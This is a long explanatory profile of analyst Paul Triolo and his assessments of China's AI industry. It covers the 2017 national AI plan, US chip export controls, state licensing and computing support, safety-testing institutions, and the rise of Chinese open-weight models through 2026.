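# Paul Triolo on China's AI companies, state strategy and distance from the US frontier

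## Paul Triolo's career, sources and way of working

Paul Triolo is an American analyst of Chinese technology who writes about China's artificial intelligence companies, the government plans that encourage them and the chips their models run on. He trained as an electrical engineer and spent more than 25 years in the US government. He now works in Washington, where he advises companies on technology policy. He has commented publicly on Chinese AI since at least 2017, so readers can compare his earlier expectations with what happened.

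### Career

Triolo's interest in China began in 1987 with a New York Times story about the country's rise, according to *Paul Triolo* (2022), a profile by the German news service Table.Media. He was then working in Silicon Valley's semiconductor industry, translating Russian and starting a course in international relations. DGA Group's *Paul Triolo*, his employer's biography of him, lists a degree in electrical engineering from Pennsylvania State University, a master's in international relations from the Catholic University, and an engineering job at a semiconductor testing firm.

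Triolo then spent more than 25 years in senior government posts, focusing on China as a technology power. According to ChinaFile, an online magazine about China, he also gave analytic support to the president and senior policymakers. In CSIS's *Paul Triolo*, an interview about his joining the Washington think tank as a non-resident associate, he said he moved into government because policymakers wanted a technical perspective that few people could supply.

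He left government for Eurasia Group, a political-risk consultancy, where he founded and ran the Geo-Technology practice. He was there by August 2017, when DigiChina's *China's 'New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan'* (2017) listed him as one of four translators of Beijing's national AI plan. DigiChina is a project, now at Stanford, that translates and analyzes Chinese technology policy. Albright Stonebridge Group announced on January 31, 2022, in *Welcoming Xiaoqing Boynton, Paul Triolo, and Kevin Allison* (2022), that he was joining as Senior Vice President for China and Technology Policy Lead. He has since become a partner at the firm, now DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group.

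Alongside his consulting, Triolo is a Non-Resident Honorary Senior Fellow on Technology at the Asia Society Policy Institute's Center for China Analysis. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), a set of dispatches from the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) held in Shanghai every July, gives this title above his section. His newsletter, AIStackDecrypted, is more recent. Wright (2025) introduced it as new in *The Truth About DeepSeek*, a conversation recorded on February 5, 2025, when the industry was widely discussing the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek.

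### The AI stack

The newsletter's name describes his method. An AI stack is the layers an AI system depends on, from chips and data centers through software tools and models to applications. Triolo said in Sinica Podcast's *Samm Sacks and Paul Triolo on WAIC 2026, Xi's AI Speech* (2026) that he now uses the "five-layer cake" of Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia. DIGITIMES's *China's AI 'five-layer cake'* lists the layers as energy, chips, infrastructure, models and applications. Triolo also includes rare earths, metals used in high-performance magnets and chipmaking equipment.

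A few terms recur at every layer. Compute is the capacity to build and run AI models. Most of it comes from graphics processing units (GPUs), and Nvidia is the leading maker. Training builds a model from data, and inference runs the finished model for users. A chip that is good for inference may be a poor choice for training. A frontier model is at or near the highest level of capability at a given date. Anyone can download, modify and run the trained parameters of an open-weight model, even if the developer keeps the training data and methods private. An American company can therefore run a Chinese open-weight model on its own servers without sending data to China.

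How far China trails the US in AI in 2026 depends on the part of the stack. It is far behind in chips. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's supply of usable high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor, is 73 times that of Huawei, the Chinese technology company that designs the main domestic alternative. The gap in models is much smaller. In *Paul Triolo on Chinese labs makings chips, SMIC, Huawei*, a July 2026 podcast interview with Differentiated Understanding, Triolo put the leading American laboratories perhaps two or three months ahead of the best Chinese ones, and asked whether so short a lead mattered. China dominates the supply of rare earths, and Triolo thinks other countries would need ten years to undo its hold on samarium-cobalt magnets.

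The method can produce an unflattering picture of China. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology newspaper, used the same layer-cake framework and judged China strong in the top layers and underdeveloped in the middle. But a score for one layer can hide its dependence on another. Triolo notes that Moonshot, a Chinese laboratory with one of the strongest open-weight models, has allegedly used Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips in Southeast Asia. If so, the quality of its model is weak evidence of the quality of Chinese chips.

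People who disagree with Triolo often disagree about how much each layer should count. Someone who believes that the first country to build a vastly superhuman system will dominate the others will care about compute and frontier models and hardly at all about magnets. Triolo doubts that scenario. He expects capabilities to arrive gradually and thinks many users need only a model that is good enough, so he gives more weight to adoption, supply chains and cost.

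### The export controls, 2019 to 2026

US export controls, which restrict sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them, are the background to most of what Triolo has written. In May 2019 the United States put Huawei on its Entity List, a register of foreign organizations to which suppliers may sell controlled American goods only with a license. A further rule in 2020 stopped Huawei from using TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactured its most advanced designs. On October 7, 2022, the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to all of China. Nvidia responded with the H800, a degraded version of its H100 chip that complied with the new limits, as Allen explained in written testimony to the House science committee. In October 2023 the Commerce Department tightened the limits to cover the H800 too. The policy was later loosened. By July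 2025, when Kuo (2025) interviewed Triolo in Shanghai, the Trump administration had decided to let Nvidia sell China the H20, a weaker chip, and it later agreed to sales of the H200, which is a couple of generations behind Nvidia's best. In July 2026 Triolo said that Beijing was letting about ten companies buy H200s and that approvals, as distinct from deliveries, would probably reach some 200,000 chips. Congress was then considering the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would write tighter chip controls into law.

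### Clients and conversations

Triolo's firm advises companies that these rules affect. The disclosure in The Wire China's *Paul Triolo* lists semiconductor, consumer electronics, social media and AI supply chain companies among the firm's clients. Triolo is the client lead for several large and medium-sized AI companies, according to ISIG's *Paul Triolo*. He works on Chinese rules as well as American ones, and told Differentiated Understanding that he deals every day with the licenses Beijing now requires for rare-earth exports.

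This gives him access to people inside the supply chain, who tell him things that no company would put in a press release. On a recent trip to China, for instance, he heard that SMIC, the country's leading contract chip manufacturer, had promised wafers to a young GPU company and then cut the allocation when a large cloud company offered more money. If the story is right, money as well as government favor decides who gets scarce Chinese chipmaking capacity. But Triolo did not name the two customers or give quantities, and he described the account as anecdotal. Outsiders cannot check it or tell how common such cases are.

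Some of this testimony is more credible than the rest. At WAIC in 2025, companies that offered AI services on Huawei hardware told Triolo that it was hard to work with and that they could not match the service they provided on Nvidia's. They also said they were under instructions to use it, and they did not want him to quote them. They had little to gain by inventing complaints about a product they had to praise in public. A year later Alvin Wang Graylin, his colleague at the Asia Society center, heard much the same from practitioners, one of whom rated Huawei's chips as "less than H100."

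Well-placed people can still be wrong or uninformed. In July 2026 Reuters and the Financial Times reported that Chinese authorities were considering restrictions on foreign access to China's best models. Leaders of Chinese laboratories told Graylin that they felt no government pressure to close their models. He wrote with colleagues that the laboratories might not yet have known, officials might have been divided, or the planned restriction might have been narrower than the reports implied. More interviews with the same laboratories would not have settled the question. Triolo, speaking the week before the conference, took the reports as a sign of early talks and thought the headline claimed more than the facts supported.

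Triolo's clients are also likely to affect what he hears about export controls. He argues that Washington undercounts what the controls cost American firms and global supply chains. Companies like those he advises bear such costs and can describe them in detail. The benefits that supporters hope for, such as a delay in Chinese military uses of AI, do not appear in a client's accounts. Even an entirely candid analyst in his position would hear much more about the costs than the benefits. Public disclosures list sectors but not individual clients, so readers cannot tell which of his judgments concern a company that pays his firm. Whatever his motives, it makes sense to compare his cost estimates with those of analysts who have different sources.

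Triolo has taken part in "Track 2" dialogues, unofficial meetings of US and Chinese experts, on semiconductors, export controls, AI and data governance, according to the 21st Century China Center's *Paul Triolo*. He publicly argues for more such contact.

### Factories and trade fairs

Triolo prefers to see things before he writes about them. He held off writing about China's humanoid robots until he had spent five days in March 2026 visiting companies in Shanghai, Liuzhou and Shenzhen, on a tour that the newsletter Tech Buzz China organized for investors, founders and executives. His account in Tech Buzz China's *On the Ground in China's Humanoid Robotics Moment* describes how he and his companions pushed and kicked a small EngineAI robot, which kept its balance. He also learned that some makers were selling dozens or hundreds of robots to research organizations, including government-backed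 laboratories, and that others were selling to factories owned by their own investors, so sales figures alone would have made demand look stronger than it was.

Triolo acknowledged that hosts choose what a visitor sees. He warned that robots' perception and planning in cluttered homes remained brittle outside "heavily curated demos." Most of his conversations on the tour were off the record, so his published account leaves out much of the detail he based his view on.

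In 2019 Huawei staff showed Triolo around the company's Shenzhen headquarters and proudly displayed its advanced chip designs. He has since used the visit to explain that Huawei was able to come back after sanctions cut off its access to TSMC's factories because its design team stayed and kept designing chips.

WAIC is the largest of his field trips, and the one where it is easiest to mistake display for performance. In 2026 he found many more Chinese chip companies exhibiting large clusters than the year before, labelled as tested or "ready" for models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and others. He pointed out that this did not mean the laboratories were training their advanced models on such machines. A Huawei engineer also explained to him the design of the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, a system that links up to 8,192 of the company's chips so they behave more like one computer. Triolo wrote that it could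 be a "game changer" once leading developers had tested it. That condition is important because he had seen only a design and an exhibit, and Huawei did not plan to deliver the full system until the last quarter of the year.

A trade fair can also make a company look less impressive than it is. Samm Sacks, a scholar of Chinese technology policy who also attended, wrote in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* that Moonshot's booth looked rather bare and offered visitors a chance to win free tokens. The company had just announced Kimi K3, the model that alarmed Washington that month.

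### Policy documents

Unlike private conversations, Chinese government texts are open to anyone who wants to check the analyst's work. The 2017 AI plan sets dated goals, so later readers can compare them with events. In the plan, the State Council, China's cabinet, also admitted that the country lacked major original results in areas including core algorithms and high-end chips, and such an admission is stronger evidence than an official boast. Triolo and his fellow translators introduced the plan as an "aspirational document," and the text cannot show whether ministries found the money or companies changed course.

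Translation requires judgment. Some choices are harmless, as when DigiChina changed "Next Generation" to "New Generation" in the plan's English title in 2018. The word *anquan* is more troublesome because it covers both "safety" and "security." Triolo explains that in Chinese debates about AI it has more often meant public safety and social stability than the loss of human control over advanced systems, a central worry of Western safety researchers. An English reader who sees "AI safety" in a translated speech may wrongly assume the speaker meant loss of control.

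Even a correct translation does not settle what the speaker meant. When Xi Jinping referred to loss of control at WAIC in 2026, Triolo called Xi's remarks on safety groundbreaking and saw the Chinese use of *anquan* beginning to widen. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in the DigiChina forum, also thought the phrase was new, but it was not clear to her from the speech or other policy signals that China's leaders shared the international safety community's worry about systems whose goals diverge from their makers'.

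## What he says Beijing's AI plans can and cannot do

The government text Triolo has discussed the longest is the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan (AIDP), which the State Council issued in July 2017. He helped translate it and doubted from the start that it would determine how well China did in AI. He argued that companies were already building much of what the government wanted, and that officials could add most where companies had little reason to invest. He still thinks companies lead, but he now describes a more active state that licenses models, subsidizes computing and helps decide who gets scarce chipmaking capacity.

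### The 2017 plan and its translators

The State Council set goals for three dates, according to DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017).

| Date | Goal for Chinese AI | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with the world's advanced level | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | Some technologies and applications lead the world | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan |
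| 2030 | China is the world's primary AI innovation center | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan |

The plan could be read as putting either companies or the state in the lead. One of its basic principles was "market-dominant," meaning that companies should choose the technical path while government plans, regulates and supports. Another was to use the socialist system's ability to "concentrate forces to do major undertakings."

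The translators also disagreed, and *China's Plan to ‘Lead’ in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017) offered three separate readings of the document. Triolo wrote his with Graham Webster, then at Yale Law School. They argued that the AIDP served the interests of the Ministry of Science and Technology, which was losing influence. The drafters had linked AI to virtually every other notable science program and called for a new AI office inside the ministry. Triolo and Webster took the admission that China lagged far behind in chips as a sign of how ambitious the plan was. They expected private companies, rather than officials, to lead the work, because the companies had the data and could pay for the best people. They wrote that those companies would put China among the world leaders in several AI applications by 2030, though "it may not be a government plan that makes ..."

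They also questioned what it would mean for one country to lead in AI, since a company might process Chinese better than anyone else and still be unable to sell the same service in other languages. That argument has held up less well. Kyle Chan (2026) of the Brookings Institution told a House committee that teams from Japan to Africa were building on models from Alibaba and DeepSeek, and that Airbnb's customer-service agent relied heavily on Alibaba's.

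Elsa Kania, an analyst of Chinese military technology, described a much larger role for the state. She saw a detailed agenda with sustained focus and significant funding, and thought China might surpass the United States. In her account, the government would pay for research that could change the field, such as brain-inspired AI and machine learning on quantum computers. It would also recruit scientists from abroad, encourage companies to buy or invest in foreign firms, and move results between civilian laboratories and the military.

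Which reading is better depends on where the next big advance would come from. Basic research with no immediate product would favor a government willing to fund it for decades, while work by engineers with a lot of data and computers would favor companies. Private companies went on to build most of China's leading models, so Triolo and Webster were closer to right on that point. But they said little about military uses, where the state is the customer and Kania's reading is more helpful.

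Rogier Creemers, the third reader, compared the AIDP to a Santa's list. He thought that some phrases were there only to placate parts of the bureaucracy, and that the drafters gave little idea of how to reach the goals except by spending money. He still expected considerable resources to follow. His criticism matters for anyone judging the plan in 2030, because with so many goals, some will be met whatever the government does.

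### Riding a wave

Seven months after the AIDP appeared, Triolo returned to it in a paper with Jimmy Goodrich, then a vice president at the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group. *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (Triolo and Goodrich, 2018) traced what each part of the government had done since the plan's release.

The science ministry had won the lead role. It ran a new implementation office with 15 other agencies, and the military had three organizations in it. The ministry also appointed an advisory committee of 27 people, most of them senior academics and only five from companies. But it was small and had powerful rivals. The National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, could hand out grants quickly and had formed an AI alliance of more than 200 companies. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, would concentrate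 on rules and standards.

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology had its own three-year plan, which Triolo and Kania translated in DigiChina's *Translation* (2018). The plan's targets for 2020 were far more exact than the AIDP's. For example, systems should recognize spoken Chinese with an average accuracy of 96 percent, and smart televisions should have more than 90 percent of the market. Such targets are easy to check, but meeting them does not show that the ministry caused the progress, since companies had already been working on speech recognition for years.

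Shanghai, Tianjin, Chengdu and Wuhan issued AI plans that mostly echoed the national ones, and a Wuhan development zone promised 200 million yuan a year for recruitment and innovation. Beijing announced an AI industrial park in its Mentougou district, but Triolo and Goodrich doubted that it would change much, since they saw no major resources behind it and AI companies preferred to be near one another. Graylin and colleagues reported that local governments were still courting AI companies in 2026 with office space and some computing, but that the companies often valued access to city and provincial leaders most. Those leaders need the companies too, because they are assessed on jobs, tax base, innovation and social stability.

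The "national team" was the best evidence for Triolo and Goodrich's thesis. In November 2017 the government named four companies and gave each a field: smart cities for Alibaba, self-driving vehicles for Baidu, medical imaging for Tencent and voice recognition for iFlytek. All four were already working in those fields, and Triolo and Goodrich wrote that officials seemed keen to take credit.

To explain what they meant by a government "riding a wave," they ranked the forces behind the growth in AI investment. The internet giants came first, because they had realized AI could turn their data into products. Then came technically skilled founders, many with foreign educations, followed by newer entrepreneurs hoping to join the boom. Companies spun off from state research institutes came last.

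They were also doubtful because Beijing had announced similar national efforts for the internet of things in 2008 and big data in 2013, and both seemed to "peter out into a regulatory abyss." They acknowledged that AI had one advantage over those efforts because Xi Jinping had taken a personal interest, which gave officials political as well as economic reasons to act.

Triolo and Goodrich expected the AIDP to matter in basic research, university teaching and chips, where China was weakest, and they thought the biggest boost would come when cities started buying smart-city systems. They were skeptical even of the state's effort on chips. The state was putting more than $40 billion into memory chips and contract manufacturing, but its main chip fund had not backed a single Chinese maker of central processors. They advised readers to watch whether that fund began investing in AI chips, as a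 sign that the planners for the two industries were working together. A related sign came seven years later, in January 2025, when the government set up a 60 billion yuan AI fund with money from the chip fund's third phase (Cao, 2025, *New AI fund in China to pour US$8 billion into early-stage projects*).

The thesis is weak because it needs a clear line between private and state activity. The authors conceded that commercial and government priorities were hard to separate, and that Beijing did not publish its total spending on AI research. They believed, plausibly, that Alibaba would have invested in smart cities without any subsidy, but they could not measure this. Venture capital makes the line even less clear because some of it is public money. Chan described a new $138 billion national venture fund with robotics among its main targets, and Wang raises the same objection in the title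 of *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*.

The AIDP's industry-size targets have a similar problem. Triolo and Goodrich noticed that mature companies had begun to reclassify themselves as AI firms. If enough of them do so, the industry can reach the trillion-yuan target without developing much new AI.

### Licenses and vouchers

By 2024 the subject had changed from face recognition and smart cities to generative AI, which produces text, images and video. In *China's Generative AI Ecosystem in 2024* (2024), Triolo and Kendra Schaefer, a partner at the Beijing consultancy Trivium China, still credited private companies with the vast majority of development. But in their account the state could now stop a product as well as encourage one.

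A company needed approval from the Cyberspace Administration to offer a large language model to the Chinese public. In about six months the regulator had approved more than 40 models and licensed 1,432 public-facing applications. It published no complete list of approved models, so companies could not always tell which ones they could safely build on. Apple gave up on using a foreign model for its Chinese phones because the regulator was unlikely to approve it, and opened talks with Baidu, Alibaba and Baichuan.

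Foreign models put regulators in a difficult position because many Chinese developers were building on open models from American companies such as Meta. In March 2024 TC260, a government standards body, issued security requirements suggesting that developers should use only models with a domestic license. In May it released a draft standard that left out an earlier clause requiring developers to use registered models. Foreign companies were unlikely to register, so the clause could have amounted to a ban on their models. Triolo and Schaefer concluded that regulators feared slowing China's own industry more than they feared foreign models, at least for the moment. The two expected the leniency to be brief. By July 2026 Beijing was reportedly worried about foreigners using Chinese models and was considering limits on their access.

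The softening fits a pattern that Singer and Sheehan (2025) describe in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*. They argue that Beijing has alternated between control and growth since 2017, depending on how strong it believes its technology and economy are. If they are right, Beijing was lenient in 2024 because it thought they were weak, and Chinese success could bring tighter rules.

The state also tried to make computing cheaper. By one estimate, cloud prices for AI startups had risen 50 percent since the previous summer. Some seventeen city governments, including Shanghai's, promised "computing vouchers" worth up to about $300,000 toward the cost of training models. A voucher that size is useful to a small company but would make little difference to Moonshot, in which Alibaba had just announced an $800 million investment.

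The national computing network is a much bigger project. The planning agency launched it in 2021 to connect data centers across the country and move more processing to the west, where land and electricity are cheaper. Arcesati, of the Mercator Institute (MERICS), described one part of it in the institute's *China’s AI development model in an era of technological deglobalization*. Peng Cheng Laboratory, a state laboratory in Shenzhen, is working with Huawei to combine different kinds of chips in one system and distribute the computing power. Its director, Gao Wen, who sat on the AIDP's advisory committee in 2017, compares the result to electricity, which users pay for without needing to know where it comes from. Arcesati thought rivalry between agencies could fragment the network and waste money. The head of China's National Data Administration similarly warned local governments against "blind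 and disorderly" construction.

In March 2024 the government also announced "AI Plus," an initiative to spread AI through traditional industries. Triolo and Schaefer expected it to resemble Internet Plus, a 2015 program that mostly benefited the big technology platforms, and could not yet tell how it would help the private companies doing the work. AI Plus has since become central to national planning. *From “Digital Foundations” to “AI Everywhere”* (Kong and Li, 2026) traces it into the recommendations for the 15th Five-Year Plan, in which the leadership treats AI as a general-purpose technology for the whole economy.

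### Who tests the models

After WAIC 2026, Triolo argued that China is building a network for AI safety, as it has in semiconductors and biotechnology, and that foreigners who kept asking where its AI safety institute was may have been asking the wrong question. Britain and the United States, by contrast, each have a central body that tests advanced models.

Triolo described a division of labor between Shanghai and Beijing in testing AI models. The Shanghai AI Laboratory builds the technical tools, including OpenCompass, a system that runs hundreds of tests on language and image models. It also trains large models, so its researchers know firsthand how they work. In Beijing, an institute at Tsinghua University and another led by the scientist Zeng Yi work on which risks to test for, including catastrophic ones. Standards bodies and AI companies also take part.

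Triolo acknowledged that the Shanghai laboratory was a weak point. It develops models, does business and receives government support, and it might have to judge its competitors' products. He found little public evidence that it could demand to see a company's model before release, or that its results affected whether regulators approved the model.

Alvin Wang Graylin, who attended the same conference, gave a less encouraging account. He reported that Chinese laboratories generally treated safety as compliance with rules they already found burdensome, and that loss of control over AI was largely absent from their priorities. Contacts close to the regulators told him that "safety" in practice meant security and control of information. Several people argued that American chip restrictions made matters worse, because laboratories short of computing power would test less thoroughly. That may be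 true, but laboratories that want more chips have an obvious reason to say so.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Triolo was mainly describing researchers who design tests, while Graylin was describing the companies and officials who would have to act on the results. Graylin also saw some safety institutions paying more attention to loss of control. But Triolo also wrote that China had largely settled the debate over whether advanced AI needs dedicated safety institutions, which is hard to reconcile with the fact that regulators are still mainly concerned with political content. Neither man reported that the Cyberspace Administration, which can already keep a model off the market, had made tests for dangerous capabilities a condition of approval. If it did, laboratories would have to take the network seriously.

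### Industrial policy and scarce chips

The state's role in distributing chips is the largest change in Triolo's account since 2018. He expects SMIC, which has limited advanced capacity, to expand in Shanghai, and the government to work with SMIC, Huawei and other chip designers to allocate the output. He also heard that SMIC favored a higher bidder, which, if true, suggests that officials do not control all of the output. Officials also ration imports of Nvidia's H200 as part of a push for self-sufficiency, according to MERICS's *In taking H200 chips, Beijing balances self-reliance goals with AI growth*.

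Rationing gives the government influence over which companies can build advanced models, but it may not use that influence well. *Full Stack* (Chan, Smith and colleagues, 2025), a study for the American research organization RAND, cites the inefficient allocation of AI chips as an example of waste in China's industrial policy.

Goodrich co-wrote that study, which makes it a useful check on his essay with Triolo. He and his colleagues attributed most of the growth in Chinese AI to private companies, but they expected state support for research, talent, computing and applications to speed up already rapid progress. They thought China would remain at least a close second to the United States. RAND's summary, *AI Race* (2025), lists three areas where the state could help: domestic chips, the supply of talent, and electricity for data centers. Triolo and Goodrich had identified the first two in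 2018 but had not discussed electricity, which has become much more important as data centers have grown.

The RAND study supports the claim that companies lead, but it weakens any suggestion that policy hardly matters. It is hard to be more exact because nobody can observe how Chinese AI would have developed without state help.

The government's role also differs from layer to layer. Chang, Arcesati and Hmaidi (2025), in *China's Drive Toward Self-Reliance in Artificial Intelligence*, found that Beijing is pursuing self-reliance at every level of the technology, but with different methods. Semiconductors, which need enormous capital, get the heaviest support, while big technology companies have the job of replacing foreign software frameworks. "Riding a wave" is therefore a fair description of the government's role in software but not in chips.

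The state may struggle to get companies to cooperate, according to Arcesati's earlier brief. She traces the current "whole-of-nation" approach, in which the government brings laboratories and firms together around shared goals, partly to the national team of 2017. In 2023 the government chose six companies, including Baidu, Huawei and Alibaba, to draft standards for large language models under the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Companies may be glad to help write standards, but she was less sure that they would share computing power and technology with smaller competitors, as the approach also requires.

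The government's effort to build a chip industry is now so large that Chan compares it to the Manhattan Project. But he does not credit the AIDP with starting it. China had been trying to build the industry for decades, and he says US export controls accelerated the effort. Triolo and Webster were right to doubt that the 2017 plan would be decisive, but the state came to matter far more in chips than the plan gave reason to expect.

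## Companies, data and talent as the drivers of Chinese AI

Triolo gives companies most of the credit for China's AI models. He has attributed their strength to their access to users' data, skilled engineers and computing power. Some of his expectations about each have held up poorly. In 2017 he doubted that a lead built on Chinese data would carry over to other countries, and in 2024 he thought Chinese developers would stay competitive mainly by using open models, most of which then came from the West. Two years later, American companies were building on Chinese open models.

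### The money behind the 2017 boom

China received 48 percent of equity investment in AI in 2017 and the United States 38 percent, according to an estimate by the research firm CB Insights that Triolo and Goodrich cited in 2018. At least 30 Chinese AI start-ups had each raised 100 million yuan or more. Triolo and Goodrich ranked internet giants such as Alibaba first among the forces behind this growth and spinoffs from state research institutes last, with skilled founders and newer entrepreneurs between them.

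The 48 percent figure covers only a single year and leaves out what companies spend on their own research, such as the $1.5 billion that Baidu planned to add to its self-driving program over three years. Triolo and Goodrich also wrote that China still had fewer AI companies than the United States. By 2024, according to Triolo and Schaefer, Chinese developers were struggling to find investment and computing, while American developers had massive resources.

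The top of the ranking has held up well, since Alibaba went on to finance most of the leading start-ups. Last place looks too low for the research institutions, because a Tsinghua University spinoff, Shengshu Technology, released a video generator in April 2024 that Triolo and Schaefer thought was probably the world's second best, after OpenAI's Sora. DeepSeek, which became the best-known Chinese laboratory, does not fit neatly into any of the four groups, because its founder paid for it with money from a hedge fund business.

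### Data

In their 2017 commentary with Creemers and colleagues, Triolo and Webster were doubtful about selling Chinese AI abroad because much data is tied to a language, a culture or a place. A self-driving car, for example, needs detailed maps of the streets it will use.

Triolo and Goodrich also warned that strict Chinese rules on keeping data in the country could stop foreign companies from moving datasets in and out of their Chinese laboratories. Alibaba and Tencent would have to comply with European privacy law. Triolo and Goodrich concluded from conversations with Chinese companies and officials that no major Chinese AI firm was yet training on data about EU citizens.

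This reasoning suited the products of 2017 better than it suits large language models. A language model can learn from text in many languages, and if its weights are open, a foreign developer can train it further on local data. The original developer's lack of local data therefore matters much less than it did for speech recognition.

By 2024 the concern was data quality. Triolo and Schaefer reported that Zhao Hejuan, a Chinese media entrepreneur, saw poor datasets as one reason China might fall as much as ten years behind once OpenAI released its next major model. They were more hopeful about video, because ByteDance, Tencent and Kuaishou held enormous collections of video and images, and Yann LeCun, then a leading AI scientist at Meta, had said that developers were running out of new text to train on. Two years later Graylin and colleagues reported that video generation was the only kind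 of AI output that Chinese customers demonstrably paid for. That fits the forecast, although sales alone cannot show that the companies succeeded because of their data.

Alvin Wang Graylin now considers health records China's most underrated advantage. At the 2026 Shanghai conference, one firm told him it had free access to data on roughly 300 million patients a year, covering more than 4,000 types of test. The president of Shanghai's Ruijin Hospital described a model that predicted serious heart problems over ten years with an AUC of about 0.78, which means that a patient who later has such a problem gets a higher risk score than one who does not about 78 percent of the time.

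That is a respectable result, but it came from a study of 150,000 people, so it shows little about the value of 300 million records. Health data also illustrates what Triolo and Webster had in mind in 2017. Patients and treatments differ between countries, so a model trained in Chinese hospitals would need testing elsewhere before doctors there could rely on it. Graylin favors a shared international pool of data partly for this reason.

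### Talent

Triolo and Goodrich counted fewer than a dozen Chinese universities with advanced AI programs in 2018, against many dozens in the United States. Finding enough qualified teachers was a "huge challenge," and they expected the shortage to continue at most universities outside the top ten. Companies made it worse by competing for the same people. Elsa Kania had already seen the companies' aggressive recruiting abroad as a sign that China had too few experts at home.

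To get around the problem, Alibaba also planned to invest $15 billion in a research academy with laboratories in seven cities, including Singapore, Moscow and Tel Aviv. The education ministry started a program with Peking University and Sinovation, a venture capital firm, to train university teachers as well as students.

In 2024 Zhao also listed the failure to retain top talent among China's weaknesses. Triolo and Schaefer reported this without measuring how many people were leaving, though they too named competition for talent as one of the industry's hard problems.

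DeepSeek's success within a year suggests that the number of university programs was a poor guide to what the best laboratory could do. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, believed that China had enough capital but lacked confidence and the ability to organize talented people, according to Stanford FSI's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*. He may be right about a single laboratory, which needs only a few exceptional people. But a hospital or factory in a smaller city hiring someone to install AI systems still depends on what ordinary universities teach.

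Triolo has lately talked more about small teams with rare skills. In July 2026 he told Differentiated Understanding that he doubted DeepSeek or Zhipu, another leading laboratory, could design its own chips within a year, because few experienced chip designers were looking for work. The computer maker Lenovo once considered building such a team but decided it would cost too much. Some of China's GPU start-ups started more easily because former Nvidia and AMD engineers founded them. Triolo also said that DeepSeek is one of the few companies with engineers who can program chips directly, without CUDA, the software layer that most developers use on Nvidia hardware.

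### Fifty developers

About 50 Chinese companies were developing models in June 2024, when Triolo and Schaefer published their survey. Robin Li, the head of Baidu, thought the country needed two or three. In the US, a few companies dominated the market, most of them backed by a large cloud provider.

The Chinese start-ups were trying to copy that arrangement. Triolo and Schaefer put seven at the center of the field: Zhipu, MiniMax, Baichuan, Moonshot, 01.AI, StepFun and Model Best. Alibaba held stakes in the first four, and Tencent was considering an investment in Moonshot. Cloud companies could invest partly in computing credits, which gave them leverage over start-ups whose computing bills were rising. Investors spread their money across several companies because nobody knew which would win. Prosperity7, the venture arm of the Saudi oil company Aramco, took the first major foreign stake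 in a Chinese generative AI company when it put $400 million into Zhipu.

Triolo and Schaefer saw no Chinese generative AI company earning significant revenue on the scale of OpenAI or Canada's Cohere. Baidu attributed 656 million yuan, about 8 percent of its cloud revenue in the last quarter of 2023, to generative AI. In May 2024, the big platforms began a price war. ByteDance cut the price of one of its better models to 0.011 US cents per thousand tokens (the short pieces of text that models process), 99.8 percent less than the price of GPT-4. The cuts mostly applied to running lightweight models, so they looked like a way to attract developers who might later pay for larger models.

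Triolo and Schaefer expected the price war to force some smaller firms out. Start-ups had to pay more for computing while charging less for their products, and their investors wanted revenue that year, sooner than American investors did. The investors were impatient because of their experience with four facial-recognition companies, SenseTime, Megvii, Yitu and CloudWalk, which had earlier attracted high valuations as the "four little dragons of AI." Only SenseTime and CloudWalk managed to list their shares, and their profits remained weak. The comparison is imperfect because the United States had also put the four companies on its Entity List over the alleged use of their products in the surveillance of Uyghurs, a problem that a chatbot company might not face.

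The field has narrowed, but not to Li's two or three. Graylin reported that more than 100 models were on show at WAIC in 2025 and far fewer in 2026. According to Fortune (2026), six Chinese companies had models in the top ten in mid-July 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use models from many suppliers. The six included three of the seven start-ups (MiniMax, Moonshot and Zhipu, now called Z.ai) and the phone maker Xiaomi, which the 2024 survey had discussed only as an investor.

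Graylin found that text models still earned little inside China and that foreign customers were supplying a growing share of the laboratories' income. There were signs of this foreign demand in 2024, when MiniMax's chat app Talkie had 11.4 million monthly users in the United States. Zhipu and MiniMax have also gone public, and Triolo called Zhipu's valuation "crazy high." The listings give early investors a way to sell their stakes, which investors in Megvii and Yitu lacked, but SenseTime still struggled to make a profit after it listed.

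### From Llama to Kimi

The biggest reversal in Triolo's account is on open models. In 2024 he and Schaefer wrote that most Chinese firms exploring generative AI relied on OpenAI, Google or open models such as Meta's Llama. Chinese developers could not match American spending on chips, so the critical question was whether Meta, Google and the French company Mistral would keep giving away better models. If they stopped, Chinese firms would have to make do with smaller models of their own. Triolo and Schaefer saw no clear Chinese counterpart to Meta.

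Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* also reports that many Chinese laboratories first built on Llama and its design. But Alibaba was already emerging as a counterpart to Meta. Triolo and Schaefer noted its claim, made that same month, that its open model Qwen2 beat Llama 3 in mathematics and coding. By mid-2025 developers had made more than 113,000 models from Qwen and 27,000 from Llama, according to *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* by Hugging Face, which runs the main website for sharing such models. The counts include experiments that nobody uses, but a fourfold difference is still meaningful.

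In July 2026 Triolo said that Coinbase, Microsoft and other American companies were considering Chinese open models or already using them in products, and that Moonshot's Kimi was very popular in the United States. He gave three reasons. First, the models were good enough for most purposes. Second, companies could run them on their own machines and keep their data away from suppliers that might later become competitors. Third, after Washington intervened in the release of Anthropic's most advanced models that year, customers feared that the US government might cut off their access to American models. He did not say how many companies had switched, and "considering or using" covers both a trial and a full replacement.

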